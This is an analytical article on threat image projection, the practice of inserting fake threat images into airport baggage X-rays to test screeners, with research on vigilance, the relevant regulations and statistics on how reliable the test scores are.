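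Chen and Howe tested a more ambitious version ten years earlier. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe proposed having one radiologist read each image and using the time saved for test events with feedback. They simulated both systems with volunteers, at a real prevalence of 4 percent. The test events, which made up about two in five images, raised the apparent prevalence to 44 percent.

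In the first experiment, with letters hidden in visual noise, the new system probably produced more hits and more false alarms, with weak evidence of a higher d′. The second used fuzzy discs that resembled tumours. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. But only 13 or 14 people read images under each system, and the comparison was demanding because it set one reader with test events against two readers without them. The study also shows that the method doesn't depend on secrecy about its purpose. Chen and Howe told their volunteers, who still became readier to report a target, that they had added the fake targets to raise the prevalence.

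### Better detection or only more reports

Most of the evidence indicates that frequent targets with feedback make people more willing to report a target. This was the main result in 2007, and it recurred with false feedback and with Chen and Howe's simulated tumours. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of prevalence on sensitivity (d′) across the literature, so there is little lost sensitivity for a remedy to restore. Results vary enough between studies, however, that some tasks may be exceptions. The 2013 screeners are the most important exception because they were professionals doing a version of their own job.

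Becker and colleagues believe that their students became more sensitive, because hits rose and false alarms did not. But the students made so few false alarms that this is hard to establish. If a student in the last experiment had started with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a change in criterion large enough to explain the extra hits would have added less than one false alarm across the 120 displays without a target. The eye movements are better evidence, because a student who looks at a target that would otherwise have gone unseen has searched better, not just accepted weaker evidence.

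Test events could also improve detection without many false alarms by reducing inattention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people disengage from a search more often when targets are rare and miss targets while their minds are elsewhere. If so, a test event that brings someone's attention back to the screen should help them detect any kind of target. This is hard to reconcile with the students who improved only on the letter that the tests showed them, but their search for a T among Ls was predictable and lasted only about half an hour.

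It is uncertain how far any of this applies to very rare targets. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2 to 5 percent of items, and few had targets in less than 1 percent. The formula predicts a large change in criterion when test events raise the apparent prevalence from one in 1,000 to one in 50. But in the successful experiments, tests or bursts made up between a sixth and two-fifths of the work, so an employer who can spare only 2 percent may see a much smaller effect.

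If monitors find more targets only because they say yes more readily, the value of the change depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose the imaginary monitor with a d′ of 2 checks 100,000 items, 100 of which are real targets. Moving from the first row of the table to the last finds about 47 more targets and adds about 24,400 false alarms, or roughly 520 for each extra target. The change is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 520 times as bad as a false alarm, and the example assumed a ratio of 100. A missed bomb on an aircraft seems easily that much worse than a second look at a bag. In breast screening, where each false alarm can lead to further tests on a frightened patient, Chen and Howe judged a false-alarm rate of 20 percent too high.

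The first extra hits bring the fewest false alarms per hit. With four test events per 1,000 items instead of 19, there are about 240 more false alarms for each additional target detected. These figures also depend on the assumption that the monitor began with the best criterion for the job. Someone who has to put up with every false alarm but will probably never hear about a miss may be far more reluctant to say yes than the employer would want. In that case, a shift towards saying yes corrects a mistake.

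## How threat image projection works at an airport X-ray machine

Threat image projection (TIP) grew out of the Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990, in which the US Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to pay more attention to the people who carry out airport security. The FAA responded with a programme called the Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, Cormier and Fobes (1996) describe its two parts, a computer course that screeners completed away from the checkpoint and TIP, which was meant to maintain their skills on the job. They expected that without TIP, screeners would grow reluctant to report threats, partly because false alarms tend to have unpleasant consequences for the screener.

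*Threat image projection system* (Google Patents), an early US patent filed in 1998 and granted in 2005, describes the procedure in detail. Airports could already test screeners by sending someone through with a fake weapon, but the inventors point out that screeners would come to recognise the tester and pay more attention when they saw that person. An airport would therefore need several testers, and measuring each screener's performance this way would cost far more.

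### One test image from start to finish

In the patent, a screener logs in with an identification number and a passcode so the software can link every result to a person. The screener's name then appears on the monitor, where a supervisor can check it. The software counts each bag as it enters the machine and checks whether a test is due. If so, it picks a threat from its library, following the mix of weapons and bombs a manager has chosen.

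The software then checks that the threat fits into the bag, because a large weapon in a small purse would obviously be fake. If it doesn't fit, the software abandons the test. Part of the fake may already have appeared on the screen by then, so a message explains what happened. If the threat does fit, it appears inside the bag, and the screener must press a "threat" button within a time limit, six seconds in the patent's example, or the test counts as a miss.

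The EU's Implementing Regulation 2015/1998, which EUR-Lex (2023), the EU's legal database, publishes in a consolidated version, requires a message in four situations:

| Test image | Screener's response | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Reports a threat | Hit |
| Present | None | Miss |
| Absent | Reports a threat | No test image was present |
| Insertion failed visibly | Any | The test failed |
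| Absent | None | No message |

The screener must get no sign that a test is coming or has begun until the message appears. The message must not cover the bag, and it stays on the screen until the screener clears it. After a hit or a miss, the fake must remain visible with the message so that screeners can see what they found or overlooked.

When a screener raises an alarm and the software has not inserted a test image, the screener needs to see a different message because the bag could contain a real bomb. The software can determine only whether it inserted a threat, not whether the alarm is correct. The patent's database has entries for hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, so it would presumably record the discovery of a real gun as a false alarm unless somebody corrected the entry.

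The second look at the bag, after the fake image disappears, matters because a screener who spotted a fake bomb may have stopped looking for anything else.

The result then goes into the log. In the patent, supervisors and managers can view reports by month or by name, but screeners can't. The machine holds only three months of data, so it displays a reminder if nobody has downloaded the results for 30 days and a more urgent one after 60. After 90 days it stops scanning bags. The EU now requires storage for at least 12 months.

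### Putting a threat into a flat X-ray image

The simplest way to insert a threat is to combine two X-ray images, one of the passenger's bag and one of a threat that someone scanned earlier on its own. An ordinary X-ray image records how much of the beam gets through at each point. For a layer of material, that share is:

transmission = e^(−μt)

Here t is the thickness of the layer, and μ measures how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. When the beam passes through one object and then another, the exponents add up, so the transmissions multiply:

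transmission of both = transmission of bag × transmission of threat

If a pile of clothes lets through 50 percent of the beam and a block of explosive lets through 60 percent, the two together let through 30 percent. The software can multiply the two percentages at every point in the image. At points outside the explosive, the second percentage is 100, so the image of the bag is unchanged there.

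Baggage scanners typically measure the beam at two energies and compare the measurements to estimate what each object is made of. They show organic material in orange and metal in blue. To get the right colours, the software has to multiply the bag and threat images separately at each energy, then add the colour. The calculation is still idealised because it leaves out scattered X-rays and the extra graininess where little of the beam gets through.

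Multiplication can also place a threat where a solid object could not be. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, mention fake threats that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. The patent's check would not prevent this, because it compares the threat with the size of the bag, not with the bag's contents.

### Whole-bag images and hold baggage

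The alternative is to show a stored image of an entire bag that actually contained a weapon or bomb when it was scanned. This requires no blending, so the threat casts the right shadows and lies where a person packed it. The EU regulation calls this whole-bag image a combined threat image, and a threat inserted into the image of a passenger's bag a fictional threat image.

Whole-bag images don't work well at a traditional checkpoint, because a screener who has just watched a red rucksack go into the machine would notice if a suitcase appeared on the monitor. The EU therefore allows them only where screeners can't see the bags going in. This is normal for hold baggage, and airports can arrange it for cabin bags by putting the screener in another room. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Approval of TIP Management Systems (TMS) and Third-Party Integration Systems (3PI)* (2023) already includes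 remote screening stations among the equipment that needs approval.

The FAA planned to use whole-bag images with InVision's CTX 5000, a hold-baggage scanner. The scanner combined ordinary X-rays with computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of a bag from many X-ray measurements. Software searched the cross-sections for explosives and cleared most bags without a person seeing them. When it raised an alarm, an operator saw the bag with the suspicious region outlined, along with data such as its density and mass, and decided whether the bag was safe. The software raised far too many false alarms for staff to search every suspicious bag by hand.

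Test images for this job need accompanying alarms, so Cormier and Fobes required InVision to insert stored images of bags complete with their alarms and data. Some bags contained a simulated bomb, and others were harmless but had set off a false alarm. The harmless bags provided a check on the method, because if operators called inserted false alarms suspicious more often than naturally occurring ones, they could probably tell which images had been inserted.

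These tests measure how well operators judge the machine's alarms. They can't show whether an operator would notice a bomb the machine missed, because the image of the bag would never appear on the operator's screen.

Some X-ray machines have auto clear software, which passes simple images without showing them to a screener. The original 2015 text of the regulation on EUR-Lex forbids this software from clearing a test image. Otherwise the software could remove some tests before a screener had a chance to respond.

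### Inserting threats into three-dimensional images

A CT scanner stores a density for each small cube of space in the bag, and each cube can hold only one object, so multiplying two images no longer works. The software has to find an empty space of the right size and replace the air with the threat, preferably where the threat rests on something instead of floating between the clothes. This is harder than placing a shadow on a flat image, and a screener who can rotate the 3D image has more chances to notice a mistake.

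Metal objects are also hard to insert realistically, because dense metal causes bright and dark streaks in the surrounding image in a real CT scan. The software has to calculate these streaks too, or an inserted gun will look too clean. By 2012, researchers had described a fully automatic method for three-dimensional scans of densely packed bags, in work that Riz à Porta and colleagues cite. Using a stored scan of a whole bag avoids both problems, provided that the screener can't see the actual bags.

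### Settings for rate, threat type and difficulty

Under the patent, an FAA security manager, who has the highest of four access levels, controls the tests. (Congress transferred airport screening to the new Transportation Security Administration after the attacks of September 11, 2001.) The manager sets the insertion rate with three numbers, called the bag ratio, bag range and randomness ratio. These make the rate depend on the number of bags screened rather than on elapsed time. If the software inserted a test every ten minutes, fakes would appear in a much larger share of bags at a quiet checkpoint than at a busy one.

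The patent does not recommend a rate, and the EU regulation requires only that the percentage be adjustable. Cormier and Fobes had too few screeners to find the best rate by experiment, so they looked for one that was practical and brought a clear benefit. They wanted the intervals between tests to vary, because they expected unpredictable tests to be much more effective than evenly spaced ones. They planned to start with two weeks of closely monitored tests and then follow the screeners for two months at a reduced rate. They also wanted to learn how rare the tests could become before they stopped motivating the screeners.

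The manager also sets the mix of threats. The patent's example is 30 percent bombs, 20 percent guns, 10 percent knives, 10 percent hazardous materials and 30 percent whole-bag images, half of which show bombs. When the whole-bag images are counted by their contents, the mix is 45 percent bombs, 30 percent guns, 15 percent knives and 10 percent hazardous materials. The students tested by Becker and colleagues improved little at finding targets that were rare among the test events. If screeners are similar, this mix might do little to help them find knives.

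Difficulty is harder to set. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) lists four influences on it: the threat itself, the angle from which it appears, the objects that overlap it, and the complexity of the bag. An airport can choose the first two when it selects images for the library. With inserted threats, the other two depend on the next passenger's bag. In a whole-bag image, all four are fixed, so every screener who sees it gets the same test.

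### How large a library has to be

Screeners can learn to recognise an image they have seen before. This concerned Cormier and Fobes because they had only a modest number of images. Under the EU regulation, the system and the size of its library should reasonably ensure that no screener sees the same whole-bag image twice within 12 months. According to the 2015 text, scanners used only for hold baggage did not have to meet this requirement until 2019.

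Suppose a screener looks at 90,000 bags a year and one in 50 is a test. Avoiding repeats would take 1,800 different whole-bag images a year. If the software draws them at random from a library of 6,000 without tracking what each screener has seen, about 245 of the 1,800 tests will be repeats. If it does track this, the same library is large enough to test the screener on every 15th bag for a year without repeats.

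Staff also have to update the library as new threats appear. The patented system lets them save an image of a newly discovered weapon on one machine and load it onto others, by Zip disk in the 1990s. In the UK, according to the CAA's *Threat image projection*, an airport that wants its library approved again has to change 10 percent of the images on or before the expiry date.

### What EU law requires

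EU training requirements give airports a reason to use TIP. People who operate X-ray equipment must do recurrent training, and their employer can provide either at least six hours of classroom or computer training in image recognition every six months, or on-the-job training with TIP. The TIP option requires a library of at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 different threat articles, and the screener must spend at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. The computer course needs only 1,000 images of 250 articles. An airport that chooses the course can still use TIP by building the training around the test images that screeners miss most often.

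For airports that have TIP, the technical standards in the same regulation require an administrator to manage the configuration and national authorities to check regularly that the images are realistic, relevant and up to date. A separate Commission decision contains further requirements. Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, reports that the Commission withheld a draft amendment to this decision because the draft contained classified information, so important details of how European airports run TIP may never have been public.

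The regulation also requires employers to evaluate each screener every six months, tell the screener the outcome, and use it to plan training for any weaknesses. Employers may also consider the outcome when the screener needs recertification, which is at least every three years. TIP records are an obvious source for these evaluations, though the regulation does not require employers to use them. Telling screeners the outcome is a change from the patent, in which they saw a message after each test but had no access to the reports.

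Before January 2026, X-ray operators always needed an evaluation of their performance on the job to be recertified. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) now lets national authorities choose between that evaluation and a practical test. It also requires a test of theoretical knowledge and a standardised test of image interpretation.

### The UK's approval system

The UK regulates TIP for cabin baggage under its National Aviation Security Programme, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. QinetiQ, a defence and security company, maintains the set of threat objects that other companies scan to make their libraries, and reviews the images for the government and the CAA. It also collects the results from UK airports and analyses them for both bodies every month.

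The CAA announced that from 2024, every TIP library for explosive detection scanners that check cabin baggage would need approval. The software that manages the tests and any connected components that could affect the scanner's performance also need approval. An airport that changes one of these components must get approval again unless the new combination is already approved. Assessors of this equipment may not make or sell TIP systems. The update notes on the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016) list the first approvals under the new regime in September 2024 and a provisional approval of a library for hold baggage in April 2026.

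The detailed UK rules are secret. The UK kept the EU's aviation security regulation after leaving the EU, then moved it chapter by chapter into a government direction to the industry. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Aviation Security (Amendment, Revocation and Consequential Provision) Regulations* (2026) explains that publishing the direction would help hostile actors get around security measures. Only the chapter on recruitment and training remains in public law, and it expires on 25 January 2027. The department says most requirements will stay the same.

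European requirements may also change soon. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) plans to review its TIP requirements for cabin and hold baggage this year. It is also preparing a paper on TIP for software that detects prohibited items automatically, and for an approach called "image on alarm". Screeners would presumably see an image only when the software raised an alarm, as CTX 5000 operators did in 1996.

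## Whether injected tests improve detection in live operation

EU law lets an employer use TIP in place of regular classroom training, on the assumption that screeners learn from it while they work. TIP could help screeners find more of the test images, help them find more real weapons, or reduce the decline in their detection during a shift. TIP records show how many test images screeners find and when, but they contain nothing about the real weapons that screeners miss.

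### The FAA's evaluation of the CTX 5000

Cormier and Fobes planned to evaluate TIP at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila, the three airports that had the CTX 5000. Screeners who had just finished the computer course would first judge a standard set of alarms in an offline test. They would then screen live baggage for eight hours without TIP and two weeks with it, and finish with a second offline test of equal difficulty. The offline tests were necessary because supervisors sometimes help with live decisions and no two screeners see the same bags.

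Cormier and Fobes set a low standard for TIP. They would count it as effective if the second score was at least roughly equal to the first, because they expected skills to fade without it. But all the screeners were to receive TIP, so the trial could not show whether their skills would have faded during two weeks without it. The screeners were also new to the machine, so practice alone could have raised their scores. Cormier and Fobes also planned to compare the early and late parts of each shift, but again with no group working without TIP.

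The final report was due in May 1997, but no results appear to be publicly available. By 1999 the FAA had installed TIP on a later model, the CTX 5500, at airports across the country. Stefani (1999), in *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment*, found that nobody had told the airlines how to use it. The FAA thought one test per 100 bags was typical, but one busy machine inserted a test about every eight bags, and operators had turned TIP off on other machines. These differences could have shown whether more frequent tests improve detection if anyone had controlled and recorded the settings. Stefani advised the FAA not to rely on any TIP data until it had proper controls, and the FAA agreed.

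Monichetti and Snyder (2000) prepared another evaluation for the FAA in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, and the FAA's technical centre ran a validation study that year. According to a letter from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002), the centre's evaluation demonstrated that TIP was useful as an additional way to measure screeners' ability to detect threats. TIP can be a good measure of that ability without improving it.

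The same letter describes the FAA's Red Team, a small unit that tried to get simulated bombs past airport security and reported high failure rates throughout its existence. After September 11, 2001, the Inspector General's staff took over this testing for a time and also found an alarming number of failures. TIP had evidently not solved the problem by then, but the failures are weak evidence against it because it was still new and badly managed, and because they involved many parts of airport security besides X-ray screening.

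### Rising scores on test images

Screeners seem to get better at finding test images. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million test events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software inserted threat images into the X-rays of 2.9 percent of cabin bags. The average hit rate was below 90 percent for the first two and a half years, then reached that level, and the differences between screeners shrank.

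Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from greater skill rather than familiarity with the images. The airport used two libraries, each with about 1,000 images showing roughly 250 objects from four angles. An average screener had 345 tests in six months, about half from each library. At that rate, a screener would see each object about 1.4 times a year, or five or six times in four years if no images were replaced, though the airport replaced at least 10 percent of them each year. Five or six times is not many, but the software told the screener what the object was after each test.

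Experience, better hiring and separate training could also have raised the scores. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, describes X-Ray Tutor, software that makes its exercises harder as a screener improves. Airports increasingly use such programs, and several also test their screeners continually with TIP. If the hit rate on test images rises after a computer course, the screeners are probably applying something they learned in the course to live work. That is evidence for the course, and TIP only measures the improvement. TIP may therefore contribute little to rising TIP scores at an airport that uses both programs.

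In a four-month field study reported in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), the hit rate on test images rose, but screeners also sent more bags for a manual search and took longer over each image. These results hint at another explanation, that screeners simply became more willing to report a threat. That change could still be useful, because a more suspicious screener will stop more real weapons, though more bags will be searched. However, seasonal changes in what passengers pack could account for some of the extra searches.

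There is some evidence that scores on test images reflect the ability to find real objects. Airports run covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item through security, and Buser and colleagues found that screeners with higher TIP hit rates also did better on these. This doesn't establish that practice with TIP transfers to real objects, because a talented screener would do well on both kinds of test even if TIP taught them nothing. A rise in covert test detection during the four years in which TIP scores rose would be better evidence, but Buser and colleagues give only one average for the whole period, 79 percent.

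### The missing comparison with screeners who have no TIP

The obvious experiment would compare how many real objects screeners working with TIP and screeners working without it find in covert tests. No such study appears to have been published. Buser repeats the common view that TIP improves detection by making threats more frequent, citing Cutler and Paddock (2009) among others, but gives no figure for the improvement.

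Real attacks are too rare to show whether injected tests improve detection. If one bag in 10 million contained a bomb, an airport that screened 10 million bags a year would receive about one bomb a year, and would need centuries to notice a moderate change in its detection rate. Guns and knives are more common, but the ones screeners miss still go uncounted. If screeners find more guns after an airport introduces threat image projection (TIP), the increase could therefore be due to better detection or to more passengers carrying guns.

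Covert tests avoid both problems because the testers know what they put in the bag. Smaller effects require more tests to detect. Suppose screeners without TIP detect 79 percent of the objects, the average at the European airport. An experiment would need about 210 covert tests in each group to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a rise to 89 percent, and about 940 in each group for a rise to 84 percent. These figures assume that the tests are independent, so an experiment that tested the same screeners repeatedly would need more. The analysis by Buser and colleagues included 1,184 covert tests over four years. A single airport could therefore detect a large benefit, but it would have to pool its results with other airports to detect a modest one.

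The United States had more than enough covert tests to compare screeners working with and without Threat Image Projection (TIP). *Aviation Security* (2016), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran roughly 6,500 a year under one programme alone. Between 2009 and 2012, some airports received new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the TIP software, and TIP remained off there for an extended period. During that time, the TSA was sending fake weapons past both screeners who had TIP and screeners who did not.

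Any comparison would have had to separate the effect of TIP from that of the new machines, and the data were also poor. Up to 14 percent of airports reported no TIP results in a given year, and the TSA had no process for checking whether airports had submitted them. It had not analysed the results nationally because it regarded TIP as a tool for local managers. The covert test results are classified, and GAO doubted their reliability too.

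An airport that believes TIP works may be unwilling to turn it off for an experiment, but it could vary the rate at random. Airports already insert test images into 1 to 4 percent of bags, so randomly chosen lanes could run at 1 percent and the rest at 4 percent for a year without leaving any screener untested. If screeners caught covert testers equally often in both groups of lanes, the extra test images would be hard to justify as a way of improving detection.

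### What TIP records show about time on task

TIP records can show whether screeners miss more threat images as a session goes on. This matters to European airports because EU rules limit continuous screening of cabin baggage to 20 minutes, and airports that move their screeners to a separate room lose time whenever people change places.

Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, examined TIP records from an international airport where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. According to Buser's summary, the hit rate fell by two percentage points during a session, but only when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute. Without a false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether the drop reflects lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion for reporting a threat.

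A two-point loss is small compared with the average of ten that Teichner found in laboratory vigilance tasks. TIP may have helped keep the loss small, but the work is also different. A screener has to make a decision about every bag, whereas someone watching Mackworth's clock could do nothing until the hand jumped. Bottles of liquid and other banned but harmless items also turn up often enough to keep a screener searching.

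In a laboratory study published in 2020, Buser and two colleagues tested how long professionals could sustain their performance without TIP. Seventy-one airport screeners examined X-ray images of cabin bags in two one-hour sessions, three to five weeks apart. One bag in eight contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and half did in the other. Some screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the rest took no breaks.

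The hit rate did not change significantly during the hour, with or without breaks. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes. (The researchers measured it with a version of d′ that lets the bell curve for threats be wider than the one for harmless bags.) The criterion also shifted after the first 20 minutes, with screeners becoming more reluctant to report a threat when threats were rarer and readier when they were common. The researchers had told the screeners how common threats would be, but the screeners apparently had to experience it before they fully adjusted. Those who worked without breaks reported more distress.

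Professional screeners can maintain their detection for an hour without TIP, at least in a quiet room where nothing is at stake and one bag in eight contains a threat. The experiment did not test whether they could do so when threats are very rare. In an earlier laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, which Buser cites, hits and false alarms both fell from the first to the fourth hour of screening, but sensitivity did not. This again suggests that screeners grew more reluctant to report threats.

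In the four-month field study at a working airport, Buser and colleagues let 22 screeners in a remote screening room work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while a control group of 19 kept to the usual 20 minutes. The researchers analyzed 1,170 sessions from the 60-minute group, with about 250,000 bags and more than 6,000 test images. Sessions averaged only about five test images each, so the researchers had to combine many sessions to see any trend.

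The hit rate stayed stable when screeners worked at a low or average pace, but declined over the session when they examined many images per minute. At every pace, they also became faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as the session went on. Buser thinks tired or busy screeners save effort by adopting a stricter criterion. The share of bags sent for a search is only a rough guide to false alarms, because many of those bags do contain a banned item, such as a large bottle of liquid.

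The results probably make long sessions look better than they are. Screeners could stop whenever they felt tired or unable to concentrate, and on average they stopped after about 35 minutes, so the data for the final minutes of the hour come mostly from people who still felt fresh. An employer who made everyone continue for an hour could see a larger decline. Differences between screeners accounted for 9.9 percent of the variation in hits, compared with 1.8 percent for time on task, pace, time of day and days since the start of the study combined.

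Everyone in the field study, including the control group, had TIP. The study could therefore compare long sessions with short ones, but it could not show whether detection would have declined more without test images. The same is true of the records that Meuter and Lacherez analysed.

Few other studies have measured the vigilance decrement in real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four, although the medical database Medline lists 608 studies of the subject. Two concerned radar. In one, a brief report that doesn't give the number of operators, detection declined after 30 minutes among people searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. In the other, researchers mixed simulated data into live air traffic, and 16 radar operators showed no decline. These results don't establish that the simulated traffic kept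 the second group alert, because the two groups did different jobs and a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest decline.

### Lifeguards and simulated phishing emails

Swimming pools test lifeguards by secretly sinking a manikin and timing how long they take to notice it. Brener and Oostman (2002), in *Lifeguards Watch, but They Don't Always See!*, reported more than 500 such tests at American pools in the summer of 2001. Lifeguards took an average of one minute and 14 seconds to notice the manikin, and noticed it within 30 seconds in 43 percent of tests. These tests measured detection during live work, but finding out whether repeated drills make lifeguards faster would require a comparison with pools that don't use drills.

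A much better experiment tested office workers. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails, which are harmless imitations of the messages criminals use to steal passwords. An employee who clicks on the link has in effect missed a test event, and usually sees a page of advice as feedback. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a large California hospital system. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. Those who clicked got one of several kinds of training or, in the control group, none.

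Training reduced the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and the wording of the email mattered far more. About 2 percent of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while about 31 percent clicked on one offering news about the vacation policy. An employer who sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June could easily credit the training for a drop in clicks caused mostly by the change of email. Similarly, if TIP test images become easier from one year to the next, higher scores could be mistaken for better detection.

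The effect was small partly because people ignored the training. Three-quarters of employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it immediately. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19 percent less likely to fail later tests, but they chose to complete it, so they may already have been more careful.

The trial is a reason not to assume that feedback after a miss will change behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about TIP than its size might suggest. Everyone received the fake emails, including the control group, so Ho and colleagues measured the effect of the training, not of the tests. If the possibility of a test made all 19,500 employees warier, the comparison would not show it. The outcome was also failure on further simulated emails, so the trial does not show whether anyone got better at spotting a real attack.

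The tests were also much less frequent than those at an airport. If an employee receives 50 emails a day, ten fakes in eight months are about one in every 850 emails, whereas screeners at the European airport got a test in about every 34 bags. A screener also can't just dismiss the feedback, because the bag needs a second look. And searching for threats is a screener's whole job, whereas phishing attacks interrupt people who are trying to do something else.

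## Measuring a person's detection rate from test events

A screener who finds 24 of 30 test images has a hit rate of 80 percent, but another 30 tests could easily bring 22 hits or 26. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly lie from the measured one. For a measured rate p in n tests, Wilson's formula, a standard one in statistics, gives the two ends of the interval:

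[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

If a screener detects 24 of 30 test threats, the 95 percent confidence interval for their detection rate is about 63 to 90 percent. The screener may therefore miss as few as one threat in ten or more than one in three.

| Tests | Hits | 95% interval for the true hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 63–90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 345 | 276 | 75–84% |
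| 1,000 | 800 | 77–82% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many tests. If the software draws every test at random from the same library, these intervals already account for the chance of getting easy or hard images.

### How many weeks it takes to tell two screeners apart

Suppose one screener finds 80 percent of test images in the long run and another finds 90 percent. For an 80 percent chance of confirming that they differ, each of them needs this many tests:

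n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 199

Showing that the weaker screener falls short of a fixed standard of 90 percent takes fewer tests, about 86, because chance affects the screener's measured detection rate but not the standard.

At the European airport studied by Buser and colleagues, the average screener had 345 tests in six months, or about 13 a week. With tests in 2.9 percent of bags, that means about 460 bags a week. This is a small number for a full-time job, but screeners there rotated between four positions at the checkpoint, and some worked part time in other areas. The same workload would give these waiting times at other insertion rates:

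| Share of bags with a test | Tests per week | Weeks to compare a screener with a 90% standard | Weeks to compare two screeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 19 | 43 |
| 2.9% | 13 | 6.5 | 15 |
| 4% | 18 | 5 | 11 |

Some employers act on much less data. In the United States, the TSA requires the security director at each airport to check TIP results every month and to send anyone below a target percentage to remedial training, according to GAO. The target is secret, but if it were 80 percent and screeners got 57 tests a month, a screener with a true hit rate of 85 percent would fall below it about one month in seven, and would have an 83 percent chance of doing so at least once in a year. A screener with a true rate of 75 percent would pass about one month in five. If each result covered six months of tests, the 85 percent screener would fail less than 1 percent of the time, and the 75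 percent screener would pass about 2 percent of the time.

### How reliable TIP scores are

Psychologists call a score reliable if the differences between people's scores mostly reflect real differences and not luck. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80 percent of the variation in scores comes from real differences. To estimate it, researchers split each person's tests into two halves and see how closely the two scores correlate. The correlation understates the reliability of the full set, because each half contains only half the tests. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If a set of tests has reliability r, a set k times as long has reliability:

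k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Buser and colleagues cite the usual advice that a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, its reliability should be at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9.

In 2005, Hofer and Schwaninger analysed TIP records for cabin and hold baggage separately. They correlated screeners' hit rates on even days with their hit rates on odd days, and their hit rates in one period with those in the next.

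| | Cabin baggage | Hold baggage |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 333 | 74 |
| Length of study | 7 months | 16 months |
| Insertion rate | 1 per 50 bags | 1 per 30 bags |
| Even and odd days, one month of data | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Even and odd days, all data | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Consecutive periods | 0.32 to 0.58 | 0.60 for one month, 0.75 for eight |

A month of hold-baggage data was more reliable than seven months of cabin data. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest that most cabin screeners found nearly all the images, which left little difference between them to measure. The screeners had practised with the same standard library for several weeks before the study. The hold-baggage library was harder, and it used whole-bag images, whose difficulty doesn't vary with a passenger's packing.

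The comparison somewhat understates the reliability of the cabin data, because Hofer and Schwaninger did not correct for splitting the tests in half. The Spearman–Brown formula raises the 0.33 to about 0.50, which is still too low for judging individuals. They also didn't report how many tests each screener had taken, so an employer could not work out how many would be enough.

Buser and colleagues used their four years of cabin data to estimate how many tests are needed to measure a screener's detection rate reliably. They put each screener's tests in order of time, paired neighbouring tests, and randomly split each pair between two halves. They repeated this 10,000 times. The Spearman–Brown formula accurately predicted how reliability rose with the number of tests. Averaged over the eight half-years, a screener needed 125 tests for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9.

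These requirements roughly doubled during the study. In the first half-year, 93 tests were enough for 0.7 and 357 for 0.9. In the last, it took 189 and 728, and no screener had 728. Even for 0.8, about 82 percent of screeners had too few tests by then, up from 25 percent at the start. The scores themselves had become more precise, but the screeners had become more alike. A simple formula shows how this can happen:

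tests needed = (r ÷ (1 − r)) × p(1 − p) ÷ (variance of true hit rates)

Here r is the desired reliability and p is the average hit rate. If true hit rates average 85 percent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a reliability of 0.7 requires 119 tests. If the average rises to 92 percent and the standard deviation shrinks to 3 points, the same reliability requires 191.

Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent. This should make it easier to tell screeners apart, but harder to compare scores from year to year, since a lower score may only mean that the images are harder. An airport that wants to track its screeners over time would have to leave part of the image library unchanged.

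### Whether TIP scores predict the detection of real objects

TIP scores can be reliable without measuring how well screeners find real weapons. For example, screeners who had learned to spot flaws in the inserted images would score consistently high. To check for this, Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests. For each test, they averaged the screener's TIP results from the six months before and after it, and controlled for the type of object, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test.

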